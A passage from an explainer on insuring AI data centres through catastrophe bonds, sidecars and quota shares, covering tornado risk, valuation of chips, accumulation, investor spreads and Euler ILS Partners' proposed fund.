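| 136 to 165 mph | 5.6% |
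| 166 to 200 mph | 3.2% |

An average F4 strike on the 2 km campus would therefore expose only about 1% of the site to winds above 135 mph, but the worst strikes would do far more damage.

Few buildings could withstand the strongest part of a violent tornado. A tornado caused EF4 damage in Mayfield, Kentucky, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Tornado Effects on Buildings*. EF4 winds start at 166 mph, but the US design standard, ASCE 7-22, sets tornado wind speeds of only 82 mph or 101 mph for a 40,000-square-foot building there, depending on how important the building is. The magazine estimates that an EF4 tornado hits a given building site in Mayfield about once every 100,000 years on average, and the standard doesn't require ordinary buildings to survive something so rare.

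The standard requires tornado design only for buildings in its two highest risk categories, which include schools and hospitals, according to a NIST study of the rules' costs. A data centre does not automatically belong in either category. ASCE (2022), the society of civil engineers that publishes the standard, says even these requirements are less strict than those for a storm shelter. An owner who wants a data centre to survive a violent tornado would have to go well beyond the code.

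If one strong strike in 20 destroyed the whole 2 km campus, which is a guess, a total loss would happen about once in 31,000 years. Jimmy Keime, head of engineering at Swiss Re, also considers a full loss very unlikely, but he told Reuters that a single data centre could cause close to $10 billion of natural catastrophe losses, according to Asia Insurance Post's report of the interview. Seo's claim therefore poorly describes what a tornado would usually do, but a lender has reason to worry about losses much smaller than $30 billion.

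Winds that do little harm to a data centre's walls could still ruin its chips. Swiss Re notes that data centres have large, low-sloped roofs with many openings for pipes and cables, and that the equipment inside is sensitive to humidity. A tornado with 100 mph winds, or a hailstorm, might open the roof and let rain in. If that were enough to write off a hall of servers, a tornado would ruin equipment along much more of its path than the part where buildings collapse. This is the strongest reason to think that estimates based on wind speed alone understate the loss.

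Tornado wind speeds are uncertain because experts usually infer them from the damage. When the Commission's researchers switched from the original Fujita scale to the Enhanced version, their estimate of the wind speed with a one-in-10-million yearly chance in the central United States fell from 300 mph to 230 mph, even though the tornadoes in their data were the same.

### Why the contents are hard to value

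Derek Blum of Moody's told Insurance Insider ILS that contents now make up 50 to 75% of a data centre's total value, up from 30 to 50% a few years ago. On a $20 billion campus, the contents would be worth $10 billion to $15 billion. A model designed for warehouses or offices, where the structure makes up more of the value, could produce a badly wrong estimate of the loss.

Nvidia chips in data centres typically last one to three years because they are used so heavily, according to Insurance Insider ILS, and their value can fall steeply in that time. The same building often holds new chips alongside older, cheaper ones. An insurer that knows only the number of servers could therefore misjudge their value, and an insurer with an accurate inventory would have to keep updating it.

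Suppose the contents of the campus are worth $14 billion when investors buy the bond, and their value falls by a third each year, to about $6.2 billion after two years. A disaster that destroys 30% of the contents would cause a loss of $4.2 billion at the start but only $1.9 billion two years later. The bond starts to pay when losses reach $3 billion. Investors would lose all their principal in the first case and none in the second, not counting damage to the buildings.

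This example assumes that the insurance pays the depreciated value. If it pays for new equipment of the same capability, the cost depends on the price of current chips. If the owner replaces the old chips with more expensive ones, the exposure goes up instead of down. Investors therefore need to know whether the policy pays depreciated value or replacement cost, and how often the owner plans to upgrade.

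How the owner houses the chips also changes the estimate. Sources told Insurance Insider ILS that storing chips individually in protective casing would limit the loss from a wildfire, just as raising them would reduce flood damage. Two data centres with identical shells and servers could suffer very different losses from the same fire. A catastrophe model would reflect this difference only if the insurer collected the details and the damage curves accounted for them.

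### What past losses reveal

Data centres have a long history of insurance claims, but few of those claims involve disasters on the scale that a bond would cover. Allianz Commercial analysed industry claims worth about €700 million ($800 million). Fire caused well over half of the cost, and natural catastrophes were the second most expensive cause. Water damage caused the most claims. At very large facilities, several incidents, such as a fire during construction work or damage to external cooling, cost $50 million to $100 million each.

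Swiss Re reports that a 15-year study by the insurer FM found a similar pattern. Fire caused 10.9% of incidents but 42.3% of the cost, while leaks and other liquid damage accounted for nearly 24% of the cost. A natural-disaster bond would not cover most of these losses.

Most published tornado incidents are near misses. In March 2008 a tornado passed within about three blocks of a major internet hub in Atlanta without causing any major outages, according to a report the next day (Miller, 2008, *Atlanta Data Centers Ride Out Tornado*). A data centre in Durham, North Carolina, lost mains power during an outbreak of at least 25 tornadoes in April 2011 but kept running on backup equipment (Dell, *The Tornado Impact on Our Durham Cloud Data Center in North Carolina*). In September 2026 a tornado touched down a few miles from a Google data centre near Amarillo (AccuWeather, 2026, *Texas tornado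 twists just miles from Google data center*).

These incidents show that backup power works when a tornado misses the building, but not how the building would fare in a direct hit.

A storm can also damage equipment while leaving the building intact. In 2018, lightning near a Microsoft data centre in Texas caused a voltage surge that shut down part of the cooling system, GeekWire reported. Some servers overheated and were damaged, and customers had problems for more than 24 hours. A catastrophe model based only on wind and hail would not account for such a loss.

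A few years without a total loss is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose 20 of the new giant campuses have each operated for two years without a total loss, a combined 40 years of operation. Even if each campus had a 7% chance of a total loss every year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. An insurer therefore couldn't tell from this record whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.01%. Older data centres have many more years of operation between them, but their buildings were smaller and held less valuable equipment.

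### Accumulation and the case for portfolios

Accumulation is the build-up of insured property that one event could damage together. It is a growing concern because developers put data centres near each other to share power, land and fibre connections. Northern Virginia has 13% of the world's data centre capacity, according to Clyde & Co. Swiss Re points to clusters within a radius of about 20 miles, including those around Abilene in Texas.

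Some types of disaster can hit more of such a cluster at once than others. The 20 km tornado in the example could not hit two campuses 20 miles (32 km) apart. In the Commission's data for the central region, fewer than 4% of the tornado records that include a path length show one longer than 20 miles. But one storm system can produce several tornadoes, along with hail and high winds, over a much wider area. Swiss Re's *Data centers* notes that a single severe storm can hit several of these closely packed sites. A hurricane crossing Texas could bring wind and flooding to many campuses at once.

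Some accumulated risk is hard for reinsurers to see. Intelligent Insurer's *Why reinsurers may be underestimating their data centre exposure* explains that several insurers may cover the same facility and then buy protection from one reinsurer under different contracts. The reinsurer may know where the data centres are but be unable to find them in its clients' data. MS Amlin's study showed which states had the most storm risk, but not how much of that risk the insurer had taken on. According to Actuarial Post's *51% of planned US data centres at risk of destructive storms*, MS Amlin uses its own database of hundreds of US projects to track the risk from clustered sites and from supporting infrastructure such as power plants.

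Rosanes (2026) reported in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* that the broker Howden has found a similar problem with catastrophe, war and liability risks, which cluster in ways that individual insurance programmes do not capture.

Accumulation helps explain why likely sponsors prefer to cover a portfolio. A reinsurer usually has many data centres on its books and does not know which one a disaster will hit. A bond on a single campus would leave the rest unprotected, while a portfolio bond could pay out for a loss at any of them and would spread legal and modelling costs over more sites.

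For investors, the advantage depends on how the bond divides its money. The table uses the 0.064% yearly chance of a strong tornado strike and pessimistically assumes that every strike uses up the cover available for that campus. The ten campuses are far enough apart that no storm hits two of them.

| $1 billion bond | Chance of any loss in a year | Loss from one strike | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
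| One campus | 0.064% | $1 billion | 0.064% |
| Ten campuses, $100 million for each | 0.64% | $100 million | 0.064% |
| Ten campuses, $1 billion for whichever is hit first | 0.64% | $1 billion | 0.64% |

With $100 million for each campus, investors lose money more often but are very unlikely to lose everything, and the expected loss stays the same. If the whole $1 billion is available to any campus, the sponsor gets much more useful protection, but investors are ten times as likely to lose all their principal and would want a higher spread.

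The risk of both portfolio bonds depends on how far apart the sites are. If all ten campuses were in the same 20-mile cluster, one hurricane could exhaust the cover for every campus, and investors in the bond that provides $100 million per campus would lose the full $1 billion.

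## Whether investors gain from taking the risk

Investors gain from a catastrophe bond if, over the years, the spread they earn exceeds the principal they lose. At a spread of 2%, the $1 billion example bond would pay them $20 million a year, against expected losses of $8 million. Whether the remaining $12 million is enough to justify the risk depends on how much they trust the loss estimate and on what else they own.

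### Who buys the bonds

Fund managers that specialise in insurance-linked securities, such as Fermat Capital and Twelve Securis, buy catastrophe bonds with money from pension funds and other institutions. Hedge funds buy them too. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that alternative investment managers were putting "unprecedented sums of money" into property cover.

The industry calls this alternative capital because it doesn't come from insurers or reinsurers. It reached a record $144.5 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Aon's *ILS Becomes ‘Foundational Reinsurance Capital’ as Sector Reaches New Heights* (2026). That was $8.5 billion more than at the end of 2025, when alternative capital made up about 17% of all reinsurance capital, based on the Aon figures in Artemis' *Alternative / ILS reinsurance capital grew 18% to $136bn in 2025* (2026).

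Catastrophe bonds account for a little under half of the total. In late November, $67.6 billion of the bonds were outstanding and $22 billion had been issued that year, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* page. SCOR Investment Partners, a fund manager, thought issuance could reach $25 billion by year-end (Willard, 2026, *Cat bond issuance can reach $25bn in 2026*). The record is $25.6 billion, set in 2025. A $1 billion data centre bond would add about 1.5% to the market, so its size alone should not be an obstacle.

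Artemis reported that catastrophe bonds returned 11.6% in 2025, with minimal losses of principal. They returned 12.5% in the year to June 2026, according to Aon's index. AM Best found that solid returns have encouraged investors to keep or increase their holdings (Willard, 2026, *Returns drive investor appetite, third-party reinsurance capital increasingly important*).

Some of this was luck, because a strong El Niño made the 2026 Atlantic hurricane season the quietest since 1983. *Insured catastrophe losses surpass $100bn in 2026* (Willard, 2026) reports that insured losses worldwide still passed $100 billion by November, but that Steve Bowen of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re considered that total no longer large enough to make much difference. Returns from two good years without a major hurricane loss are a poor guide to what investors will earn over twenty years.

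### How abundant money lowers spreads

If investors order more of a new bond than is on offer, the sponsor can sell more bonds, cut the spread or both. In the second quarter of 2026 sponsors mostly did both. Of the 71 classes of notes for which Artemis had size data, 39 grew during marketing and one shrank. Of the 70 with full pricing data, 60 ended up with a spread below the midpoint of the initial range, and the average fall was about 10%.

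Cash from old bonds added to the pressure, because bonds worth $9.6 billion ended in the same quarter and many of the investors wanted to put that money back into the market. The total included nearly $2.4 billion that sponsors repaid early.

The average multiple, which is the spread divided by the expected loss, has more than halved since 2023. The table applies the second-quarter averages to the example bond, which has an expected loss of 0.8%.

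| Second quarter of | Average multiple | Yearly spread on the example bond | Left after expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.82 | $38.6 million | $30.6 million |
| 2025 | 3.14 | $25.1 million | $17.1 million |
| 2026 | 2.29 | $18.3 million | $10.3 million |

The multiple also measures how far the model can underestimate the expected loss before investors do worse, on average, than if they had held only the government debt in the collateral account. At a multiple of 4.82, the true expected loss could be almost five times the estimate, compared with only 2.3 times at a multiple of 2.29.

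That margin may be acceptable for hurricanes, because modellers can check their estimates against decades of claims. It is thin for AI data centres, which have no such record.

A few classes of notes with low expected losses still paid more than ten times those losses in the second quarter. A spread of 2% would be low even in this market. The lowest spread Artemis recorded in the quarter was 1.95%, on the safest notes of a German flood bond called Yardstick Re, and only 7% of the quarter's issuance paid 3% or less.

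The average spread in the second quarter was 6.63%, which left 3.74 percentage points after expected losses, while the example bond, with a 2% spread, would leave 1.2 points. The example bond is much safer, so it should pay less, but it ties up the same amount of cash. A fund that wanted the highest return on its cash would probably buy the average bond, unless the data centre bond had some other benefit for its portfolio.

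A bond that covered only tornadoes at one inland campus would leave far more room for error. The rough estimate for such a campus was a 0.064% yearly chance of a strong tornado strike. Even if every strike wiped out the bond, investors would expect to lose $640,000 a year and would earn $20 million. They would still expect to profit if the true risk were 30 times higher. The sponsor would have doubts, since it would pay $20 million a year for protection worth $640,000 on average.

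Falling spreads could make investors more or less willing to take on new risks. Some will look for higher returns than another Florida hurricane bond offers. Others may leave the market, and AM Best's *Best's Special Report* (2026) suggested in March that investors might take profits instead of reinvesting them. A major hurricane would destroy some of the capital and push spreads back up. A sponsor that wants cheap protection for a data centre therefore has a reason to issue while capital is plentiful, but investors have an equally good reason to wait for spreads to rise.

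### What correlation and diversification mean

Correlation measures how closely two investments move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise and fall together, and at 0 they have no tendency to do so. Diversification means holding investments that are unlikely to lose money at the same time.

For two bonds that each have a yearly chance *p* of losing everything and otherwise lose nothing, the correlation is:

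**Correlation = (P(both lose) − p²) / (p(1 − p))**

If *p* is 1% and the two disasters are independent, the chance that both bonds lose in the same year is 0.01%, and the correlation is 0. If half of the disasters that wipe out one bond also wipe out the other, the chance rises to 0.5% and the correlation to about 0.5. An investor who holds both is then 50 times as likely to lose everything in one year, although neither bond is riskier on its own.

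This kind of link may not show up in past returns. If a data centre bond loses money once in a century, ten years of prices will probably include no loss. The bond's measured correlation with technology shares could then be close to zero, even if a disaster would hit both. Investors can't learn from past prices what would happen in that disaster, so they have to work it out.

### The case for adding data centres to a portfolio

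Catastrophe bonds attract investors mainly because tornadoes don't depend on share prices. Investors usually lose money on shares because profits disappoint or interest rates rise, and neither makes a storm more likely. Shares and bonds can also fall together, as they were doing in April 2026. Dinesh Pawar, who runs the insurance debt business at Twelve Securis, told a conference in Miami that month that investors were looking for new types of risk. He described "huge demand" among the firm's clients, according to Artemis' *Investors show huge interest in data centre risk*.

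Bonds covering data centres could also spread the risk within a catastrophe bond portfolio. A fund that wants to avoid depending on a few hurricanes has limited alternatives. North American perils accounted for 90.1% of issuance in the year to June 2026, according to Aon, and only about 6% of second-quarter issuance had no exposure to the United States.

If a $1 billion fund would lose $400 million in a severe Florida hurricane, swapping $50 million of its Florida bonds for a bond on a data centre campus in Ohio would reduce that loss to $350 million. The fund would take on a small chance of losing $50 million to a tornado, but the tornado and the hurricane are very unlikely to happen in the same year. The swap may hardly change the fund's total expected loss, but it would make its worst year less bad.

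Investors already accept lower multiples on earthquake bonds in return for this benefit. Howden also thinks that capital markets are well structured to absorb natural catastrophe risk from data centres (Willard, 2026, *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat risks*). Howden is a broker and would earn fees from such deals, but its argument is reasonably sound for a site far from the risks a fund already carries.

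### Pawar's objections

Pawar also gave the most detailed public case against the bonds. Technology companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres. If a data centre went down, Pawar argued, the company's debt could lose value, the stock market might fall and the headlines would be bad. A fund that had promised its clients returns unrelated to the markets would then have to explain why it held a bond exposed to the same failure.

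The other objection is that a fund with systems built for hurricanes and earthquakes would have to learn how to model data centres, possibly for "just one line item in your portfolio". Pawar said the firm would need to study the operators, the clustering of sites and the attachment points, among other things. The attachment points might have to be much higher than usual because the property is so valuable. Pawar also saw business interruption as a major issue.

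The sums support this objection. Suppose a $2 billion fund buys about $30 million of the example bond, in proportion to its share of the market. At a spread of 2%, it earns $600,000 a year and expects to lose $240,000. The remaining $360,000, less than 0.02% of the fund, has to pay for the engineers, models and lawyers needed to assess the deal. If the fund could reuse the work on ten similar bonds, the cost would matter much less.

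Pawar therefore wanted to see a regular supply of deals before committing the firm's time. Seven months later, Artemis reported that data centre catastrophe bonds were still being designed. Each fund would prefer others to go first, so the sponsor of the first bond may have to pay investors extra to make the analysis worthwhile, or provide much of the analysis itself.

Cyber bonds are a partial precedent because they also brought an unfamiliar risk to the market. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, found that investors in recent cyber deals wanted securities they could resell and preferred to cover only rare, extreme events. A data centre bond with a high attachment point could meet both preferences. Private contracts would be harder to resell, and Twelve Securis warns in Artemis' market report that, after a disaster, investors' money can stay tied up in them past the expected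 date.

Luca Albertini of the investment manager Leadenhall argued that data centre risk needs the right fund structures (Willard, 2026, *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*). A manager could, for example, put the bonds in a separate fund for clients who had chosen that risk. That would deal with the awkward conversation Pawar described, but it would not reduce the correlation.

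### The overlap with Texas

A new data centre may also be in a place where investors already hold a lot of risk. Artemis reported John Seo as saying that Fermat once had no exposure to Texas, but that the state is now the second largest exposure in the capital markets. California has dropped to fourth. In May 2026, the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association sponsored a $750 million bond covering several perils in the state.

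Thunderstorms are a growing part of that exposure. Verisk figures in Artemis' market report show that Texas accounted for 13% of insured US thunderstorm losses from 1998 to 2005 and 23% from 2021 to 2025. Over the same period, major thunderstorm events affecting the state rose from 6 to 32 a year. Verisk also notes that more catastrophe bonds now cover several perils or add up losses from many events, so thunderstorms could cost investors more than they have recently.

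A bond covering a campus near Abilene would diversify a fund that owned mostly Florida hurricane bonds. It would diversify a fund less if the fund already protected insurers of Texas homes, although the overlap would depend on how far the homes were from the campus. Seo's argument that AI is moving economic activity into the middle of the country therefore supports both the view that these bonds diversify a fund and the view that they add little diversification, because the sites are new but much of the other risk that investors have taken on there is also new.

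### Three events compared

The arguments for and against diversification apply to different events. The table shows what would probably happen to three kinds of investment, assuming the example bond covers a campus in Texas.

| Event | Data centre bond | Other catastrophe bonds | AI companies' shares and debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tornado causes $10 billion of damage at the campus | loses everything | mostly unaffected | could fall, especially debt tied to the campus |
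| A hurricane damages Texas homes and causes $5 billion of damage at the campus | loses everything | those covering Texas hurricanes could lose heavily | could fall |
| AI companies lose half their value, with no physical damage | keeps its principal | keep their principal | fall sharply |

The tornado might have a modest effect on large technology companies. A company worth $2 trillion would lose 0.5% of its value if it bore the whole $10 billion loss itself, and insurance would probably cover most of that. Its shares could fall further if it had no spare computing power and had to turn customers away. Debt secured only on the campus is at much greater risk. An investor who held both that debt and the catastrophe bond could lose on both, though some of the insurance money might go towards repaying the debt.

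The tornado could also affect some catastrophe bonds that do not mention data centres. Insured damage at the campus would normally count towards the total that triggers industry-loss bonds, which, by Aon's count, made up 16.5% of recent issuance.

An ILS fund with 1.5% of its money in the data centre bond would lose that 1.5% in the tornado. Pawar's concern about markets is right in principle, but at this scale it would mostly hurt the fund's sales pitch. It would become a serious financial problem if data centres grew to 10 or 20% of the portfolio.

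A single hurricane could trigger both the data centre bond and a fund's other catastrophe bonds. A $1 billion fund with $150 million in Texas hurricane bonds and $15 million in the data centre bond could lose all $165 million. If it had bought ten similar bonds on campuses in the hurricane's path, it could lose $300 million. Diversification could fail in this way even if share prices didn't move, and the data centre loss would add to an already terrible year for the fund.

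A fall in AI values is the event in which the bond would do best. The investors' principal sits in a fund that holds government debt, and without a disaster the sponsor would have no claim on it. The bond's market price could still drop if hedge funds sold it to cover losses elsewhere, but an investor who held it to maturity would get the principal back.

The spread would be less secure. A large reinsurer could keep paying it through an AI slump, while a developer that had sponsored the bond through its own captive might go bankrupt. The bond would then probably end early, and investors would get their principal back but miss the remaining payments. A slump would also stop new construction, ending the flow of deals that would justify a fund's investment in learning about data centres.

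A disaster can make markets fall, as Pawar described, but a market fall can cause losses on a natural-disaster bond only if it makes disasters more frequent or more damaging. It can't cause a tornado, but a bankrupt owner might neglect the roof and drains, so that the next storm did more damage. Falling chip prices would reduce losses, because the equipment a storm could destroy would be worth less.

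The second link is much stronger for some other kinds of insurance. A policy covering cancelled projects could face many claims if AI companies lost value. Pawar's example, a "big system outage", is also closer to a cyber or business interruption loss than to the disasters covered by the example bond. Investors who want diversification therefore have good reason to prefer a bond limited to natural disasters.

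### Whether everyone in the chain can earn enough

Artemis explained that, to meet Gianfranco Lot's proviso about the economics, the price has to let the broker, the insurer, the reinsurer and the investors all make money.

The table traces one year's premium for the $1 billion layer between $3 billion and $4 billion of damage. The reinsurer takes on the whole layer and passes it to the bond investors. The premium, commission and costs are illustrative.

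| | Spread of 2% | Spread of 3.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Premium paid by the owner | $30 million | $30 million |
| Broker's commission | $3 million | $3 million |
| Insurer's costs and profit | $4 million | $4 million |
| Yearly cost of arranging the bond | $1 million | $1 million |
| Spread paid to investors | $20 million | $32 million |
| Left for the reinsurer | $2 million | −$10 million |

At a spread of 2%, the reinsurer makes a small profit and keeps almost none of the risk. At 3.2%, the spread that matched Recoletos Re's margin over expected loss, the bond costs the reinsurer more than the owner paid for the insurance. The reinsurer would then have to charge more, cover a smaller layer or keep the risk itself.

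A reinsurer may find it cheapest to keep the risk itself, because it does not have to set aside $1 billion in cash for one layer. It would prefer to pass the risk on through a bond once it had so much exposure to one area that insuring another campus there no longer spread its risk. Bond investors are therefore more likely to be offered risk from the sites that reinsurers find hardest to cover.

For other risks, partnerships with outside investors have helped reinsurers consistently earn more than their cost of capital, according to an AM Best report covered by Willard (2026) in *Maturing alternative capital partnerships help reinsurers exceed cost of capital*. But those partnerships mostly involve familiar risks, where nobody has to pay extra because of doubts about the risk model.

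The AM Best webinar that Willard covered in December left price and concentration unresolved. The ILS leaders who spoke there thought the market could absorb data centre exposures, which is plausible for a single bond. Ten bonds of $1 billion each would make up about 13% of the market once they were added to it, and data centres are so clustered that several of the bonds could easily cover sites in the path of one storm. Investors would want a higher spread for each bond they added in the same area, but the example chain has only $2 million a year to spare.

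## Sidecars and quota shares as alternatives to catastrophe bonds

The example catastrophe bond protects its sponsor only when a disaster causes more than $3 billion of damage to one campus. Under a quota share, an insurer passes on a fixed percentage of its premiums and claims, so reinsurers or investors help pay for small losses as well as large ones. Zurich chose this kind of contract for its data centre deal in August 2026, and the fund manager Euler ILS Partners wants to use one too.

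### How the contracts differ

In a quota share, the reinsurer pays its share of claims and also pays the insurer a ceding commission towards the cost of finding customers and handling claims. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and has a 20% quota share with a 25% commission. The reinsurer receives $20 million, returns $5 million as commission and owes 20% of any claims.

An ordinary reinsurer pays claims under a quota share from its general funds. In a sidecar, investors fund a separate vehicle that takes the quota share.

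In private collateralised reinsurance, investors put up the full limit in advance. The contract can cover a share of every loss, like a quota share, or a single layer of losses, like a catastrophe bond. A private contract for the layer between $3 billion and $4 billion would pay the same claims as the example bond but would be much harder for an investor to sell.

The table shows typical terms, though the parties can negotiate others.

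| | Losses shared | Who selects the risks | How long investors commit money | Whether investors can sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bond | those within one layer | the sponsor, but investors can study a model of the portfolio before buying | about three years | yes, to other institutions |
| Sidecar | a fixed percentage of every covered loss | the insurer, often after investors have committed their money | one to a few years, or longer if claims are unsettled | rarely |
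| Private collateralised reinsurance | a layer or a percentage | the insurer, within limits that the investor negotiates | about one year, or longer if claims are unsettled | rarely |
| Quota share with an ordinary reinsurer | a fixed percentage of every covered loss | the insurer | no money set aside in advance | no |

### A 20% quota share compared with a $1 billion bond

Suppose an insurer covers a campus for up to $5 billion of damage and wants to pass on part of the risk. It can buy a 20% quota share or sponsor the example bond. Investors could lose at most $1 billion under either contract.

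| Loss from a natural disaster | Quota share pays | Bond pays | Insurer bears with the quota share | Insurer bears with the bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $100 million | nothing | $400 million | $500 million |
| $2 billion | $400 million | nothing | $1.6 billion | $2 billion |
| $4 billion | $800 million | $1 billion | $3.2 billion | $3 billion |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |

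Both contracts pay $750 million when the loss is $3.75 billion, because that is 20% of the loss and also the amount by which the loss exceeds the bond's attachment point. The quota share pays more for smaller losses, and the bond pays more for losses between $3.75 billion and $5 billion.

A quota share of the whole policy would also pay 20% of the cost of a fire caused by a faulty battery, while the bond would pay nothing. But the insurer gives up 20% of its premium, less the commission, even in years when nothing goes wrong. With the bond, it keeps the whole premium and pays investors a spread.

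Both contracts can help an insurer offer a higher limit. For a quota share, the calculation is:

**Largest limit = most the insurer will risk / (1 − share passed on)**

An insurer willing to lose $1 billion on one campus could offer $1.25 billion of cover if it ceded 20% of the risk through a quota share, $2 billion if it ceded 50% and $5 billion if it ceded 80%. Insurers therefore depend heavily on reinsurers for the largest sites.

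A catastrophe bond could raise the insurer's limit as much as a 50% quota share, with the same $1 billion from investors. If the insurer bore the first $1 billion of damage from natural disasters and the bond covered the next $1 billion, the insurer could offer $2 billion of cover for such damage. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether the insurer wants help with smaller losses and whether it would rather give up premium or pay a spread.

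### What a sidecar asks of investors

Investors in a sidecar have to trust the insurer's judgement. They agree to cover a type of business, such as data centres in North America, and the insurer decides which sites to accept and what to charge. The investors don't have to assess every site, but they can lose money if the insurer chooses badly.

An insurer's incentive to choose risks carefully depends on how much of the risk it keeps. Suppose it charges $100 million in premiums for business that produces $95 million of claims and costs $15 million to run, for a loss of $10 million. If the insurer receives a 25% commission on the premium it passes on, it still makes money on that part, because running the business costs only 15% of the premium.

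| Share passed to investors | Insurer's result | Investors' result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | loses $6 million | lose $4 million |
| 90% | gains $8 million | lose $18 million |

If investors take a 20% share of unprofitable business, they and the insurer both lose money, so both have a reason to avoid it, but if investors take 90%, the insurer profits at their expense. Investors can reduce this danger by requiring the insurer to keep a substantial share or by tying the commission to the size of the claims.

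Investors may also have to wait for their money. Suppose a tornado hits a campus shortly before a $1 billion sidecar ends, and early estimates put the damage between $1 billion and $2 billion. The investors' 20% share would be between $200 million and $400 million, and the contract may allow the insurer to hold back the higher amount. If the final loss is $1.25 billion, the investors owe only $250 million, so the insurer held back $150 million more than it needed. If the investors had hoped to earn 15% a year on that money but the collateral account paid 3%, a two-year delay would cost them about $36 million.

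Fund managers call this trapped capital. According to Artemis' *Insurance Linked Securities Interviews* page, the investment adviser Resolute Global Partners sees trapped capital and "stacked fees" (charges at more than one level) as continuing problems for traditional collateralised deals. Resolute was presenting an alternative to those deals, but trapped capital is a real problem and could be severe for data centres, where engineers may need months to find out which servers still work. Catastrophe bonds can trap capital too, but their holders can try to sell them.

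Construction policies can extend the wait further. If a sidecar covers all the policies an insurer issues in 2027, and one of them insures a three-year building project that starts in December, the sidecar's investors could face claims until the end of 2030. A sidecar that covered only losses occurring in 2027 would end sooner, but the insurer would need new protection for the remaining years of the project.

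### Euler's proposed $1 billion fund

Niklaus Hilti, chief investment officer of Euler ILS Partners, told Bloomberg in April 2026 that the firm wanted about $1 billion from institutional investors for a data centre sidecar and expected returns above 15%. Euler was formed in a 2024 management buyout of Credit Suisse's insurance-linked investment business. It was still arranging a partnership with an insurer, according to the interview, which Insurance Journal carried. Hilti called the plan "an historic opportunity" and said no insurance-linked product had specifically targeted data centres before.

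The fund's scope is less certain. In March Hilti told Insurance Insider ILS that Euler's ambition was "to start towards $1bn of cat coverage for data centres", which suggests a quota share of catastrophe losses only. The April interview described the fund more broadly, as taking on some of the insurance risk tied to data centres. A fund limited to catastrophes would avoid most claims for fires and leaks but would also receive less premium.

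The target return is more than three times what investors in the example bond could expect, which is roughly 4% after losses, including income from the collateral. One way to reach it would be to back policies on several campuses with the same $1 billion, since a disaster is unlikely to hit more than one of them in the same year.

The table shows how this could work, using illustrative figures. The insurer covers each campus for up to $5 billion and charges $150 million a year, and the sidecar takes 20%. Claims average 30% of premiums, the commission is 25% and the collateral earns 3%.

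| Yearly figures for investors | One campus | Nine campuses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of premiums | $30 million | $270 million |
| Commission paid to the insurer | −$7.5 million | −$67.5 million |
| Expected claims | −$9 million | −$81 million |
| Income from collateral | $30 million | $30 million |
| Expected profit | $43.5 million | $151.5 million |
| Expected return on $1 billion | 4.4% | 15.2% |

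If the sidecar covered one campus, investors would do about as well as with the bond. If it covered nine, they would reach Hilti's target before the fund manager's fees, but their 20% share of the nine limits would total $9 billion. The contract would therefore have to cap their losses at the $1 billion in the account. A single $5 billion loss would use up that amount, and the insurer would have to bear the sidecar's share of any later claims.

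If each campus had a 0.5% annual chance of such a loss, investors would have a 4.4% annual chance of losing everything. The chance would be lower if disasters tended to hit several campuses at once, but then each disaster would cost the insurer more.

Such a fund would also need a very large insurance partner. Nine campuses at $150 million each would bring in $1.35 billion a year in premiums, about an eighth of what Aon expects data centres worldwide to pay in 2026. Euler could reach its target with fewer campuses if it charged more or accepted riskier business.

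Artemis' *Euler ILS Partners sees $1bn fund opportunity for data centre sidecar risk* notes that a quota share would align investors with the insurer writing the policies. This argument for Euler's plan is reasonable if the insurer keeps enough of the risk.

Hilti spoke about data centres again at a conference in London on 1 September. Artemis' *Cat bond and ILS market well-positioned for disciplined, continued growth* (2026) summarised the panel's view that the industry still had to work out the exact structures. It did not report a launch of the Euler fund.

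### The oil-rig precedent

Hilti's main evidence that such a fund can succeed is an earlier fund for oil rigs. After an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, demand for rig insurance jumped and traditional insurers struggled to meet it. Hilti's team at Credit Suisse raised money from institutions for a fund that backed one insurer's policies on about 200 high-value rigs. The fund lasted two years and returned between 18% and 24%, according to Hilti.

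Outside investors backed a specialist insurer when other cover was short, which is a useful precedent for setting up the proposed data centre fund. The team behind the fund has done this before. Hilti said that when insurers no longer needed the money, "we basically give investors their capital back and pull out".

The returns are weaker evidence because the figures come only from Hilti, who has a new fund to sell, and it is unclear from the interview whether they are yearly or cover the full two years. A total of 18 to 24% over two years would be about 9 to 11% a year, well below the data centre fund's target. If the figures were yearly, investors would have earned roughly 39 to 54% in total.

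Two years is also a short record. A fund might return 20% in a good year but have a 10% chance each year of losing half its money. Its average return would be only 13% (90% of 20%, minus 10% of 50%), but it would have an 81% chance of returning 20% two years in a row.

The rig vehicle had some advantages that a data centre fund would lack. It covered about 200 rigs, so the loss of one would probably have been manageable, though a hurricane could have damaged several. In the nine-campus example, one disaster could wipe out the fund. Insurers also had decades of claims from offshore drilling, but they have very few from AI data centres.

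Prices may be less favourable for investors too. Investors arrived after Deepwater Horizon, when the disaster had just made cover scarce. By contrast, S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* forecasts that reinsurance prices will fall further in 2027 because both reinsurers and outside investors have ample capacity. A data centre fund might still charge high prices if it covered only the largest campuses, where insurers have the most trouble assembling enough cover. But a reinsurer with spare capital could undercut it, and would not have to earn 15% on $1 billion of cash.

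Investors could also find it harder to leave the market. The rig vehicle met a shortage that eased within a couple of years. In a commentary covered by Artemis, Aon described digital infrastructure as having "concentrated values and long-dated demand", so an insurer relying on Euler's money might need it for much longer. If investors withdrew after two years, the insurer would have to replace their money or offer less cover to customers who were still building. Longer demand would give a successful fund more time to earn money, but it would weaken Hilti's promise of an easy exit.

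### Which deals involve outside investors

Several arrangements that the trade press discussed alongside catastrophe bonds are ordinary reinsurance, as far as anyone has disclosed. The exceptions are either proposals or quite small.

| Arrangement | Size | Status | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's sidecar | about $1 billion | proposed, with no launch reported by September 2026 | institutional investors |
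| Zurich's construction quota share | up to $1 billion | announced in August 2026 | reinsurance, with no outside investors named |
| Aon's data centre treaty | up to $5 billion | placed by early 2026 | reinsurance, with no outside investors named |
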